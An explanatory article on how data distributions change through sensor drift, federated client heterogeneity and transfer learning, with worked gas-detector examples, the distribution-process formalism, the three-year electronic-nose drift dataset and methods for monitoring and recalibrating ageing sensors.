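# Sensor drift, federated data heterogeneity and transfer learning: three sources of changing data distributions

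## What does it mean for a data distribution to change, and what are the three sources?

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It has many causes, including three that each have their own literature. In sensor drift, a sensor's readings change as it ages. In federated learning on heterogeneous data, several hospitals or factories train a model together although their data differ. Transfer learning applies when, for example, a company replaces an instrument or moves a model to a new setting and wants to keep most of what the model has learned.

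### The data distribution

A predictive model takes an input, X, and estimates a quantity, Y. In a spam filter, X is the text of a message and Y is whether it is spam. Engineers train the model on examples with known X and Y, adjusting it until its estimates are close to the right answers. Statisticians treat these examples as random draws from a joint probability distribution P(X,Y), the data distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of input and answer.

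Ordinary training assumes that the data distribution never changes. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of methods for monitoring changing environments, states the classical assumption that all samples in training, testing and application are drawn independently from one distribution. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) describes the same assumption for batch learning, in which a model trains once on a fixed collection of data. Engineers estimate a model's future error from its error on held-out test examples, and the estimate holds only if future data resemble the test data. If the distribution changes from P to Q, the test score still measures performance under P, but users get the model's performance under Q.

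Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first version, P(X) is the frequency of each input and P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input, which is the relationship a predictive model is trained to estimate. In the second, P(Y) is the frequency of each answer and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs for a given answer. The second version often follows the order of physical events. For example, gas is present at some concentration, and a detector then responds to it.

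Shifts are usually classified by which factor of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes. Under **covariate shift**, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days and then used in rain and snow. The pictures look different, but what counts as a car has not changed. Under **label shift**, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. Under **concept shift**, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. The paper's example is a patient who develops resistance to a drug, so the same dose has a different effect.

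These categories overlap more than their names suggest. Suppose a warning light comes on in 90% of the hours when there is a gas leak and in 10% of the hours when there is none. If one hour in a hundred has a leak, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a leak when the light is on as 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. If leaks become ten times as common, that probability rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. This is label shift, because the light still comes on at the same rates with and without a leak, yet P(Y|X) has changed a great deal. Label shift is distinctive because it is easy to correct. Anyone who knows the new frequency of each answer can multiply the old P(Y|X) by the ratio of new to old frequencies and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, which gives the new P(Y|X) without retraining.

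### A gas detector that loses half its sensitivity

Hydrogen sulfide is a poisonous gas that smells of rotten eggs. According to NIOSH's *Hydrogen sulfide*, an entry in the chemical guide of the US workplace-safety institute, the recommended ceiling is 10 parts per million (ppm) over ten minutes, and the sense of smell tires too quickly to serve as a warning. A workplace therefore needs a detector. Let its reading be

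x = a·c + b

where c is the true concentration in ppm, a is the gain (how strongly the sensor responds) and b is the offset (what it reads in clean air). An alarm is due whenever c exceeds 10.

When the detector is new, a = 1 and b = 0, so a reading of 6 means 6 ppm and no alarm is due. Over the following years the gain falls to 0.5. A reading of 6 now means 6 / 0.5 = 12 ppm, and an alarm is due. If the device still sounds an alarm only for readings above 10, it gives no alarm until the concentration exceeds 20 ppm, twice the limit. The air has not changed, but P(Y|X) has, because the probability that an alarm is due at a reading of 6 has gone from 0 to 1. An offset error can instead cause false alarms. If b rises from 0 to 4 while the gain stays at 1, a reading of 6 means only 2 ppm, and the device raises false alarms between 6 and 10 ppm.

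The halved gain also changes P(X), because every reading is half what it would have been. Both factors therefore change in the first factorisation. In the second, only P(X|Y) changes, since dangerous air is as frequent as before. If a plant instead installs better ventilation that halves the true concentrations while the detector stays sound, the readings also fall by half. But a reading of 6 still means 6 ppm, so this is covariate shift and the old alarm rule remains correct. The formula simplifies real instruments, and *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) adds measurement noise and faults in the path that carries data from the instrument to the computer.

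A change in P(Y|X) is not enough on its own to identify the cause. Suppose the detector works perfectly and the safety authority lowers the limit from 10 ppm to 5. The alarm should now sound when the reading exceeds 5, which is also the correct rule under the old limit for a detector that has lost half its gain. Barboza and colleagues describe data as the output of a chain of mechanisms, each of which computes one variable from its causes, and they classify changes by which mechanism changed. In their terms the new limit is "target drift", a change in how Y is produced, whereas the ageing detector is a change further along the chain, in how the reading is produced. They argue that shifts that look similar in P(X,Y) can need quite different remedies. In this example, recalibrating the detector corrects the loss of gain but does not adjust for a new limit.

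The type of shift still matters for how to respond. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compares policies for reacting to change on artificial data streams of 20,000 samples, with the change at the halfway point. On a stream where the rule linking inputs to answers changed, a model that never adapted reached 60.4% accuracy, and one that retrained after each alarm reached 86.2%. On a stream with pure covariate shift, retraining raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6% and used 2,000 labelled examples. Retraining gained little there because the model was already accurate on the new inputs. But a model can fail under covariate shift if the new inputs are far from its training data. Oda treats the extreme case, where old and new inputs barely overlap, as a separate diagnosis that calls for collecting fresh data.

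### Ageing sensors, scattered data and new settings

**Sensor drift** is a gradual change in how a sensor responds to the same physical quantity. Metrology, the science of measurement, calls this *instrumental drift*. JCGM's International Vocabulary of Metrology defines it as a "continuous or incremental change over time in indication" caused by changes in the instrument's own properties. A note to the entry excludes changes in the quantity being measured and in any recognised "influence quantity", a condition such as temperature that affects the reading but is not what is being measured. A detector that reads low on cold mornings because of a known temperature effect is therefore not drifting.

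The best-known public record of sensor drift is UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012). It comes from an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors whose combined responses let a classifier identify the gas. Sixteen sensors took 13,910 measurements of six gases, in ten batches that run from month 1 to month 36. A computer controlled the gas delivery, so the correct gas is known for every measurement. In cross-validation within each of the first nine batches, where a classifier trains on part of the batch and predicts the rest, it identified the gas correctly at least 98.8% of the time. The sensors' responses therefore still differed clearly from gas to gas in the ninth batch, which combines months 24 and 30. The challenge is to keep a classifier trained on earlier batches accurate on later ones.

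*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines **federated learning** as a setting in which several clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together under a central server while each client's raw data stay where they are. The server combines the clients' model updates, most simply by averaging them. The clients' data distributions usually differ, which is called client heterogeneity or "non-IID" data. The paper gives the example of people who write the same words with strokes of different width and slant, which is a difference in P(X). It also notes that pictures of kangaroos come only from Australia or from zoos, which is a difference in P(Y). Both kinds of difference can exist at a single moment. In the gas example, a firm with a refinery and an office block would see high readings at one site and almost none at the other on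 the same afternoon.

**Transfer learning** reuses a model or data from one setting (the source domain) in another (the target domain). Hinder and colleagues describe the usual approach in deep learning, which is to train first on a large dataset for a similar task and then fine-tune on the small dataset at hand. When the task stays the same and only the data distribution differs, this is usually called domain adaptation. The plainest case is new equipment. Suppose the plant replaces its detector with another make, for which a = 0.8 and b = 1. At 10 ppm the new device reads 9, so the old alarm rule now triggers only at 11.25 ppm. The readings have changed because the instrument is different, not because it has aged. New surroundings can also cause errors when the instrument stays the same. In a standard example that Barboza and colleagues repeat, an image classifier learns to recognise cows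 partly by the green pasture behind them and then fails on cows standing on a beach.

### A process, a property and a procedure

Sensor drift, client heterogeneity and transfer learning are different kinds of things. Sensor drift is a physical process inside an instrument. Client heterogeneity is a difference in data between holders, whatever its cause. Transfer learning is a procedure that engineers choose because two settings differ. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not the sensor readings. In a transfer project, the distribution changes because the instrument or its surroundings are new, and this mismatch exists before fine-tuning begins.

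One situation can therefore involve all three sources. If ten sites bought their detectors in different years, sensor drift will make their data differ, which is client heterogeneity. Fine-tuning a model from the site with the newest detector for the site with the oldest is transfer learning. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these cases by using "shift" for differences between clients and "drift" for change within one client over time, and it lists sensor conditions among the causes of drift.

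### Three meanings of "drift"

"Sensor drift" refers to a change in an instrument's response, while "concept drift", a term from research on data streams (data that arrive continuously), refers to a change in the data distribution. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines concept drift as any change in P(X,Y) over time, whether in P(X), P(Y|X) or both. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses the same broad definition and, like much of this literature, calls a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift". Real drift is the data-stream term for concept shift.

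Other authors use "concept drift" more narrowly, and in different ways. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer models that track a physical system as it runs, reserves the term for changes in P(Y|X) and lists sensor degradation among the causes. In federated learning, Avent and colleagues apply it to clients whose P(X|Y) differs, and *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) applies it to clients whose P(Y|X) differs. Neither federated use requires a change over time. Readers therefore have to check how a paper defines the term before drawing any conclusion about the data.

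In "client drift", the weights of a federated model move toward each client's own optimum during local training, while the data stay the same. Differences between the clients' data, known as client heterogeneity, cause this. Suppose a model has a single weight w and two clients, one whose loss (its measure of error) is w² and one whose loss is 9(w − 1)². The average of the two losses is smallest at w = 0.9. If each client trains alone for long enough, however, they settle at 0 and 1, and the server averages these to 0.5. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) prove in *SCAFFOLD*, which proposes a correction for client drift, that the problem persists even when every client takes part and uses all its data at every step.

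*Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "concept drift" most broadly. It lists as forms of drift the passage of time, the collection of data at different locations, as in federated learning, and changes in equipment or sensors, with sensor drift and applications of transfer learning as examples. The paper can group these because its abstract "time" can be a clock reading, a place or a computing node, each with its own data distribution. This is mathematically sound, but it means that two factories sampled in the same minute can exhibit "drift". The list of changes also includes transfer learning, which can only stand for the new equipment or setting that led someone to use it.

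## How are the three formally alike, and where do they differ?

When a sensor ages, several hospitals train a model together, or a plant replaces an instrument, each sample has an index that records when, where or with which device it was taken. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2019) builds a general model of changing data around this index. Later papers call the model a distribution process, and it covers all three cases with one definition and one theorem. The cases differ in how the index values relate to one another, what data can still be collected, and whose errors count.

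### The distribution process

A distribution process consists of an index set, a probability P_T of sampling at each index value, and a data distribution D_t for each value t. Each sample comes from drawing an index value T from P_T and then drawing the data from D_T. For a gas detector that runs all year, the index set is the year, P_T describes how often the detector records at each time, and D_t is the distribution of its readings at time t.

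Older definitions for data streams had no P_T and counted a stream as drifting if any two of its samples had different distributions. Hinder and colleagues point out in their 2023 survey that this makes drift a property of the sample. Two people could record the same source over the same period at different rates, and only one record would contain drift. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) adds the practical objection that nobody can estimate a distribution from the single sample it produced. It therefore uses random index values, as the distribution process does.

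The definition then runs as follows. Draw two index values, s and t, independently from P_T. The process has drift if there is a chance above zero that their distributions differ:

P_T²({(s,t) : D_s ≠ D_t}) > 0

Here P_T² is the probability for the pair of draws. If a sensor misbehaves only at one instant in a continuous year, the chance of sampling that instant is zero, so no data could reveal the fault and the process has no drift. With a finite index set, such as four sites that all supply data, drift means that at least two distributions differ.

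The central theorem is that a process has no drift exactly when the data and the index are independent. The proof is short for a finite index set. If every D_t is the same distribution D, the probability that a sample falls in a set A and has index t is D(A) · P_T(t), which is the definition of independence. Conversely, if the data and the index are independent, the distribution of the data given T = t, which is D_t, is the same for every t.

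Suppose an old and a new detector each supply half of all readings, and 60% of the old detector's readings and 20% of the new one's are above 6 ppm. Overall, 40% of readings are then above 6 ppm. If readings were independent of the detector, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of them would be both from the new detector and above 6 ppm. The actual share is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, so the data depend on the index, which here is the detector.

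The theorem turns change detection into a test of independence. The 2019 paper uses this in a detector that attaches a time to each reading in a window and tests whether reading and time are related. The usual alternative, comparing an earlier window with a later one, can miss fast periodic change. For example, if the mean reading follows a sine wave and each window covers whole periods, the two windows have the same distribution. A related approach trains a classifier to predict the index from the data, which it can do better than chance only if the data and the index are related. Maximum independence domain adaptation uses the theorem to correct for change rather than detect it, by extracting features that carry as little information about the index as possible.

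Dependence can still be hard to find in a small sample. In *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual samples that a change affects, meaning those whose content makes some index values more likely than they are under P_T. In their hardest test, photographs of a tench (a fish) showed its head on one side before the change and on the other side afterwards, while the other images did not change. They used 500 images, 98 of them affected, because no method beat chance with fewer. On two easier image collections, 120 images with 10 affected were enough.

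### The conditional version

The theorem covers every kind of change at once. In the conditional version for concept shift, P(Y|X) is the same across the index exactly when Y is independent of the index given X, meaning that once the input is known, the index gives no further information about the answer. In the earlier gas example, the date still gives information about the answer after the reading is known if the detector has lost half its gain, but not if better ventilation has lowered the readings.

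One sentence in the 2023 survey by Hinder and colleagues reverses this, equating real drift (concept shift) with conditional *independence*, rather than *dependence*, of label and time given the data. The survey's version of the main theorem has a similar slip. It correctly equates the absence of drift with independence, but the formula that follows is the condition for dependence.

The conditional version is also limited because data can reveal concept shift only for inputs that occur under more than one index value. Suppose the old device recorded only readings below 5 and the new one only readings above 5. The reading then determines the device, so Y is independent of the index given X, whatever the true rules are.

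### Weeks, sites and devices as index values

The index in the definition need not be a time. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) states that its results also hold when the index is a computing node in federated learning, and the 2026 paper on localisation extends its definitions to federated and transfer learning. The model is also still used for its original purpose. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), on detecting cyberattacks in network traffic, adopts both the definition and the independence criterion.

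Researchers in federated learning arrived at the same structure separately. Kairouz and colleagues, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe federated data as coming from two draws, first a client i from a distribution Q over the available clients, then an example from that client's own distribution P_i. This is a distribution process in which Q replaces P_T and P_i replaces D_t. In transfer learning, the index has two values, source and target. If a classifier can tell which site a reading came from, the clients' distributions therefore differ, just as the distribution changes over time if a classifier can tell which week a reading came from.

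### What the formalism leaves out

The model is this general because it assumes nothing about how index values relate to one another. In practice the relations matter a great deal:

| | Ageing sensor | Federated clients | New equipment or domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index values | Points in time, in order | Clients, usually in no order | Two: source and target |
| Data still available to collect | Present and future only | More from any client that takes part | A little from the target |
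| Unseen case to predict | The next period | A new client | None |
| Objective | Low error now | Low weighted error over all clients | Low error on the target |

**Time** has an order, but the independence theorem does not use it. Shuffling the week labels, so that all of week 3's readings become week 1's and so on, leaves the data exactly as dependent on the index as before. *An Algorithm-Centered Approach To Model Streaming Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines a time window as any suitable set of time points, which need not be an interval. Order matters only when it is added as an assumption, for example by placing the index on the real line. The 2019 paper proves that drift then implies a change point, a moment before and after which the average distributions differ. For clients, the equivalent result is only that some group of them has a different pooled distribution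 from the rest.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) contrasts time series with exchangeable data, whose joint distribution is the same in any order. Reordering a time series generally changes its joint distribution. Distributions at neighbouring times are also usually similar. For example, a sensor behaves much the same on day 100 as on day 99. A distribution process allows D_t to jump arbitrarily at every instant, so continuity has to be added as a separate assumption. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift* (2025) uses a Markov chain, in which the next distribution depends only on the current one. The formal model also allows a fresh draw from the distribution at any t, but in practice no one can go back to last March and take more readings.

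**Clients** exist at the same time. *Non-IID data and Continual Learning processes in Federated Learning* (Criado, Casado and colleagues, 2021) defines client heterogeneity without a time index, assuming that all local data are available from the start. Under that assumption the differences between clients persist, and a server can return to a client in a later round and find the same distribution. Neighbouring sites may still share weather, suppliers or patients, in which case the distance between them is informative, as time is for sensor drift.

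The sampling probability also differs in meaning. For a sensor, it is the recording schedule. In federated learning, it depends on which clients take part, and Criado and colleagues note that some systems accept only devices that are plugged in, well connected and idle. Phones that people rarely charge will then be under-represented, however common they are.

When a plant moves to new equipment, the index has only two values, the old instrument (the source) and the new one (the target). The source dataset is fixed because the old instrument may be gone, and the target dataset is small because the new one has just been installed. P_T therefore reflects little more than the sizes of the two datasets. If an engineer pools 10,000 old readings with a mean of 10 and 50 new ones with a mean of 7, the pooled mean is 100,350 / 10,050, or about 9.99. The sample sizes don't change how much the two distributions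 differ, but a model trained on the pool learns almost nothing about the new instrument.

### Three objectives

For a stream over time, the aim is low error now. Much of the theory bounds that error with an inequality that the 2022 paper by Hinder and colleagues summarises:

error in the current window ≤ error in the training window + discrepancy

The discrepancy is the largest difference in error between the two windows for any model in the class under consideration. Because it is a worst case, it can be large even when the change does not affect the boundary between a model's answers. According to the paper, few practical algorithms use the inequality, and most instead compare a model's recent errors with its earlier ones.

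Federated learning usually aims for a low weighted average error over all clients. In federated averaging, the standard method, Criado and colleagues give the weight of client i as M_i / M, its number of samples divided by the total. The choice of weights can change the best model. Suppose four sites have mean readings of 10, 9, 8 and 7, and the model is a single number chosen to minimize the weighted average squared error. With equal weights, the best number is 8.5. If the site with mean 7 holds 70% of the data and the other three hold 10% each, weighting by sample count makes the best number 0.7 × 7 + 0.1 × (10 + 9 + 8) = 7.6.

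In transfer learning, only the error on the target counts. Source data are useful only to the extent that they reduce that error, and an engineer can discard them if they increase it.

These objectives can lead to different results even when the rule linking X to Y never changes, as an example from the 2022 paper shows. The input is two numbers, and the answer is "positive" when their product is positive. In one window the first number is always negative, and in the other it is always positive. Within each window, the sign of the second number decides the answer, so a linear model, which separates answers with a straight line, can be perfect. But the direction of the linear rule is opposite in the two windows, so no single line works for both. A linear model retrained each week does well if the windows are successive weeks, but no shared linear model does well if they are two clients.

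The outcome depends on the type of model as well as on the data. The same paper proves that covariate shift cannot cause this conflict for k-nearest neighbours or decision trees, which are flexible enough to fit both windows at once. In experiments on standard datasets, adding data from a window with a different P(X) helped these two models the most but did not help a linear support vector machine or a perceptron.

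Some methods also combine objectives. *FedDAA* (2025), a method for clients whose data change over time, trains several global models to perform well on both the current data and the previous time step's data, with the objective summed over all clients.

### Four means, three predictions

Suppose four batches of readings have means of 10, 9, 8 and 7. If they come from one detector in four successive weeks, the mean falls by 1 each week and the natural forecast for the fifth week is 6. This forecast depends on the order of the means. If they had come in the order 9, 7, 10 and 8, the best-fitting straight line would be flat and the forecast would be 8.5.

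If the batches come from four sites in the same week, their order is arbitrary, and the best guess for a fifth site of the same kind is the average, 8.5. The sites' standard deviation is √(5/3), or about 1.3, so a fifth site with a mean of 7 or 10 would not be surprising. (With only four sites the average is uncertain, which raises the standard deviation for a fifth site's mean to about 1.4.) But if the sites are evenly spaced along a line downwind of a leak, their order matters, and a fifth site one step further on should have a mean of about 6.

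Now suppose an old device and its replacement sample the same air, and their batches have means of 10 and 7. If the new device always reads 3 lower, adding 3 to its readings lets the plant keep the old alarm rule. But the new device might instead read 70% of the old value, which would also turn 10 into 7. Comparing the devices at another concentration would show which correction to use. At an old reading of 20, the new device would read 17 in the first case and 14 in the second. The difference between these two devices can't be extrapolated to a third make.

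A test of independence gives the same result whether the four batches are weeks or sites, provided the readings in each batch are the same. The predictions of 6 and 8.5 come from what the analyst knows about the index.

### When observations depend on one another

A distribution process also assumes that the samples are independent of one another once the index values are known. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) separates the two ways a stream can fail to be "independent and identically distributed". Drift violates "identically distributed", and temporal dependence violates "independent". Temporal dependence means one observation changes the probabilities for another, as this hour's temperature does for the next hour's.

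*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) argues that a stream with drift always has temporal dependence. After a change, an observer no longer expects samples from the old distribution, so recent samples help predict the next one. This is compatible with the distribution process, where samples are independent given that each D_t is fixed and each sample's index value is known. The samples become dependent for an observer who does not know the current distribution and has to infer it from recent data.

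Real time series are harder to handle because each moment has only one value. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) compares a stream of ballots with the temperature of an object. Collecting more ballots within an hour gives a better estimate of how people vote in that hour. Taking a thousand temperature readings within the hour gives a better picture of one curve, but not of the distribution that curve came from. A longer period would supply more information, but the distribution may change during it. The paper calls this the uncertainty principle of drift learning.

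The paper shows that defining drift in a time series as the absence of stationarity can miss changes within a single history. It calls a process stationary if its value has the same distribution at every moment, taken over all the histories that could have occurred. For example, a signal might start at +1 or −1 with equal probability and switch sign once, at a random moment. At any given time it is −1 with probability one half, so the process is stationary, yet every history has an abrupt change. In the paper's experiment, a standard change-point detector located the switch to within two samples every time, whether or not the process was stationary.

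Many independent histories of the same process remove the difficulty. Single readings, each taken at a random time from a different history, form an ordinary distribution process. This process has no drift exactly when the underlying process is stationary, except possibly on a set of times with zero probability of being sampled. (The theorem as printed has "drift" where its proof establishes "no drift".) A hundred identical detectors in similar air could supply such histories, but a hundred heterogeneous clients could not, because their histories come from different processes.

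The paper proposes a different criterion, consistency, for a single history. The analyst first chooses a family of expected patterns, such as constant levels, straight lines or seasonal cycles. A history is consistent if splitting it into windows and fitting a separate pattern to each gives no better fit than one pattern for the whole. The weekly means of 10, 9, 8 and 7 are consistent with straight lines, because one line fits them perfectly. They are inconsistent with constant levels, because a single level of 8.5 leaves a total squared error of 5, while separate levels for the first and last two weeks reduce it to 1. A steady decline therefore counts as a change if the chosen family is constant levels, but not if it is straight lines.

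In tests on artificial signals, with 1,000 runs per setting, a method based on this idea was the only one that could detect a shift in the timing of a repeating signal. Three established drift detectors worked only when the signal jumped without an underlying trend or slowed down drastically. The paper leaves open how to define a distribution process for dependent data.

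## How does an ageing sensor change the data, and how is that tracked and corrected?

Most research on sensor drift concerns metal-oxide gas sensors, which are cheap and respond to many gases but age noticeably. Each is a thin film, often of tin dioxide, on a small heater. According to *Correction Model for Metal Oxide Sensor Drift*, the film usually works at 200 to 500 °C. Oxygen from the air binds to the hot surface, and when another gas reacts with this oxygen, the film's electrical resistance changes. The size of that change depends on how much reactive surface the gas can reach, and this surface changes as the sensor ages.

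### Heat, poisons and water

Constant heat makes the grains of the film grow and fuse, which leaves less surface and fewer pores. According to *Rational Design and Fabrication of MEMS Gas Sensors With Long-Term Stability*, a 2025 review of miniature gas sensors, the platinum or palladium particles that manufacturers put on the film as catalysts also migrate and clump together. Sulfur compounds, nitrogen oxides and vapours that contain silicon poison the film by binding so strongly that they cover its reactive sites. Hydrogen sulfide is one of these poisons, so a metal-oxide hydrogen sulfide detector can lose sensitivity through contact with the gas it detects.

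Water from humid air reacts with the oxygen on the film's surface, which immediately lowers the film's sensitivity and its resistance in clean air, as *Metal Oxide Gas Sensors* explains. This is not drift under the metrological definition, because humidity is a recognised influence quantity. Long exposure also changes the film itself, which does count as drift. The 2025 review describes a tin-dioxide film on which 96 months of humid air produced a hydroxide layer 20 to 35 nanometres thick, which kept oxygen and gas away from the surface.

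Sensors change fastest when they are new. In *Gas-Sensing Performance of M-Doped CuO-Based Thin Films Working at Different Temperatures*, the resistance of copper-oxide films in air settled along an exponential curve over three days at 250 °C, and commercial sensors usually need two to seven days of such conditioning before use. According to *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose*, manufacturers generally remove this early drift through accelerated ageing, and the drift users see develops mainly over months or longer.

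### Gain and baseline

The simplest model of all this is the earlier detector formula with a gain a(t) and an offset b(t) that depend on time:

x(t) = a(t)·c + b(t) + noise

The offset b(t) is also called the baseline. A loss of reactive surface lowers a(t), while a change in the film's resistance in clean air moves b(t). *Not All Those Who Drift Are Lost* (Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form for dissolved-oxygen sensors in water.

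Two readings at known concentrations are enough to calculate the gain a and the baseline b. If an old detector reads 1 in clean air and 7 at 10 ppm, its baseline is 1 and its gain is (7 − 1) / 10 = 0.6. A reading of 6.4 then corresponds to (6.4 − 1) / 0.6 = 9 ppm. With the factory values of a = 1 and b = 0, the detector would report 6.4 ppm.

An electronic nose is harder to correct because each of its sensors has its own gain for each gas. Suppose gas A gives readings of 8 and 4 on two sensors, and gas B gives 4 and 8. A classifier can tell them apart at any concentration by the ratio of the readings, 2:1 or 1:2. If the first sensor loses three quarters of its gain, gas A gives 2 and 4, the same as gas B at half the concentration, so the classifier confidently identifies it as gas B.

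Real sensors can age noticeably within months. In *Learning Domain-Invariant Subspace using Domain Features and Independence Maximization*, Yan, Kou and Zhang (2016) used two electronic noses to collect breath samples from patients. On one of the sensors, a signal of 0.3 volts indicated a low concentration on day 0 and a high one on day 150, which is an example of concept shift.

### Thirty-six months of one sensor array

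The standard test of these ideas is the 36-month electronic-nose data set described earlier, which Alexander Vergara and colleagues recorded with six gases in ten batches. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes the procedure. The array held 16 sensors, four of each of four commercial types, in a 60-millilitre chamber. Each measurement consisted of 50 seconds of dry air to establish the baseline, 100 seconds of gas and 200 seconds of clean air for recovery. Heater voltage, flow and air humidity stayed constant. The gases came in random order, whereas *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) found that a popular wind-tunnel data set had recorded its gases in separate blocks. Eight numbers summarise each sensor's response, which makes 128 features per measurement.

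Yan and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on batch 1 and applied it unchanged to every later batch. It identified the gas correctly 80.5% of the time in batch 2 and 48.8% of the time in batch 10. Accuracy fell unevenly, from 69.6% in batch 4 back up to 77.4% in batch 6, then down to 64.2%, 52.0% and 47.9% in batches 7, 8 and 9. Even in batch 10 the classifier did better than guessing, which would score 16.7% because the batch has 600 measurements of each gas.

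Yan and colleagues partly corrected the data even for this "uncorrected" classifier. They rescaled each feature to mean zero and unit variance within each batch, which removes any shift or stretch that affects a whole feature equally. A working device would have to collect a full batch before it could classify the first sample this way. Zhang and Zhang (2015), in *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems*, report much lower accuracies for a support vector machine trained on batch 1: 74.4% on batch 2, 18.3% on batch 5 and 34.5% on batch 10. The two studies also used different classifiers, so the rescaling may explain only part of the gap.

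The mixture of gases also varies strongly between batches, as *Anchor PCA* (2026) points out. Ammonia makes up 43% of batch 2 and 7% of batch 4, and batches 3 to 5 contain no toluene. These changes in the mixture are label shift, and rescaling can then cause classification errors. Suppose gas A always reads 2 and gas B always reads 8, and the first batch is 80% A. Its mean is 3.2, so subtracting the mean puts A at −1.2 and B at 4.8, with the boundary halfway between them at 1.8. A later batch from the same healthy sensor is 80% B and has a mean of 6.8. Subtracting that mean puts B at 1.2, below the boundary, so the classifier labels every sample of B as A.

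The time between measurements also varies. Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* that the recording included a deliberate five-month gap to induce contamination. The list of months has two gaps of that length, one before month 30 and one before month 36 (batch 10). Low scores on the last batch may therefore reflect both a long interruption and three years of use.

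There are few alternatives to the older drift datasets. In *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025) published a newer dataset of 700 recordings made with 62 sensors over twelve months, partly because some older drift data lack experimental detail.

### Reference samples and the cumulative sum

The most direct way to monitor a sensor is to measure a reference sample at regular intervals. The sample's true value is known, so a lasting change in the reading cannot come from the air.

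Suppose a new sensor reads 10 for a reference gas, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, and the reading falls by 0.025 a week. A common rule is to raise an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations below the original value, which here means below 9.4. Without noise, the reading would reach that limit after 0.6 / 0.025 = 24 weeks.

A cumulative sum adds up small deviations instead of judging each reading alone. Every week it takes the shortfall, subtracts an allowance for harmless variation, and adds the result to a running total that cannot go below zero:

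S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + (10 − x(t)) − 0.1)

The alarm sounds when S reaches 1.0. Again ignoring noise, the shortfall first exceeds the allowance of 0.1 in week 5, when S becomes 0.025. The weekly additions then grow to 0.05, 0.075 and so on. S is 0.9 in week 12 and 1.125 in week 13, when the alarm sounds. By then the reading has fallen by only 0.325, well inside the three-standard-deviation limit.

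The cumulative sum detects the drift earlier without raising more false alarms. On a healthy sensor, noise alone pushes a reading below 9.4 about once in 740 weeks, while a standard approximation gives about one false alarm in 940 weeks for the cumulative sum. When the sensor is drifting, noise narrows the cumulative sum's lead. A single noisy reading can cross the limit early, so the simple rule is more likely than not to have raised an alarm by week 16. Noise brings the cumulative sum's alarm forward by less, because the total averages over several weeks.

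One reference sample is not enough to tell whether a sensor's gain or its baseline has changed. A reading that is 0.325 too low at 10 ppm could mean that the gain has fallen by 3.25% or that the baseline has fallen by 0.325. At 20 ppm, the reading would be 0.65 too low in the first case and 0.325 too low in the second. Measuring a second reference, most simply clean air, distinguishes the two faults.

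### Deciding when to calibrate

Reference measurements take time, so a site with many sensors has to decide which ones to check and how often. Hurst and colleagues studied this with four dissolved-oxygen sensors in a tank of water. For 17 days they alternately bubbled air through the tank for three hours and nitrogen for two, so the true oxygen level swung between saturation and zero. All four sensors lost sensitivity, but by very different amounts.

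At each calibration, they estimated the gain and baseline from a few readings near zero and near saturation, using an optical sensor as the reference. They then fitted a smooth curve to each coefficient over time with Gaussian process regression, which provides an uncertainty for each estimate and gives less weight to imprecise calibrations. They compared this with the usual practice of keeping the latest calibration until the next one.

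When the curve could use calibrations from both before and after a reading, the mean squared error fell by about 90% for the sensor that drifted most and by 17% to 27% for the other three. When it could use only past calibrations, as a live system must, the error fell by 30% for the worst sensor and hardly changed for the others. Interpolating between two known calibrations usually gives a good estimate of the gain, but extrapolating from past ones is much less reliable.

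Their scheduling method keeps the total number of calibrations fixed and gives more of them to the sensors with the most uncertain estimates. Suppose there are four sensors, the budget allows an average of one calibration per sensor every 50 hours, and no sensor may go more than 100 hours without one. The budget is then 4 / 50 = 0.08 calibrations an hour, of which 4 / 100 = 0.04 is reserved for calibrating each sensor every 100 hours. The remaining 0.04 is divided among the sensors in proportion to their share of the total uncertainty. A sensor with 55% of the uncertainty gets 0.01 + 0.022 = 0.032 calibrations an hour, or one every 31 hours. The other three, with 15% each, get 0.016 an hour each, or one every 62.5 hours.

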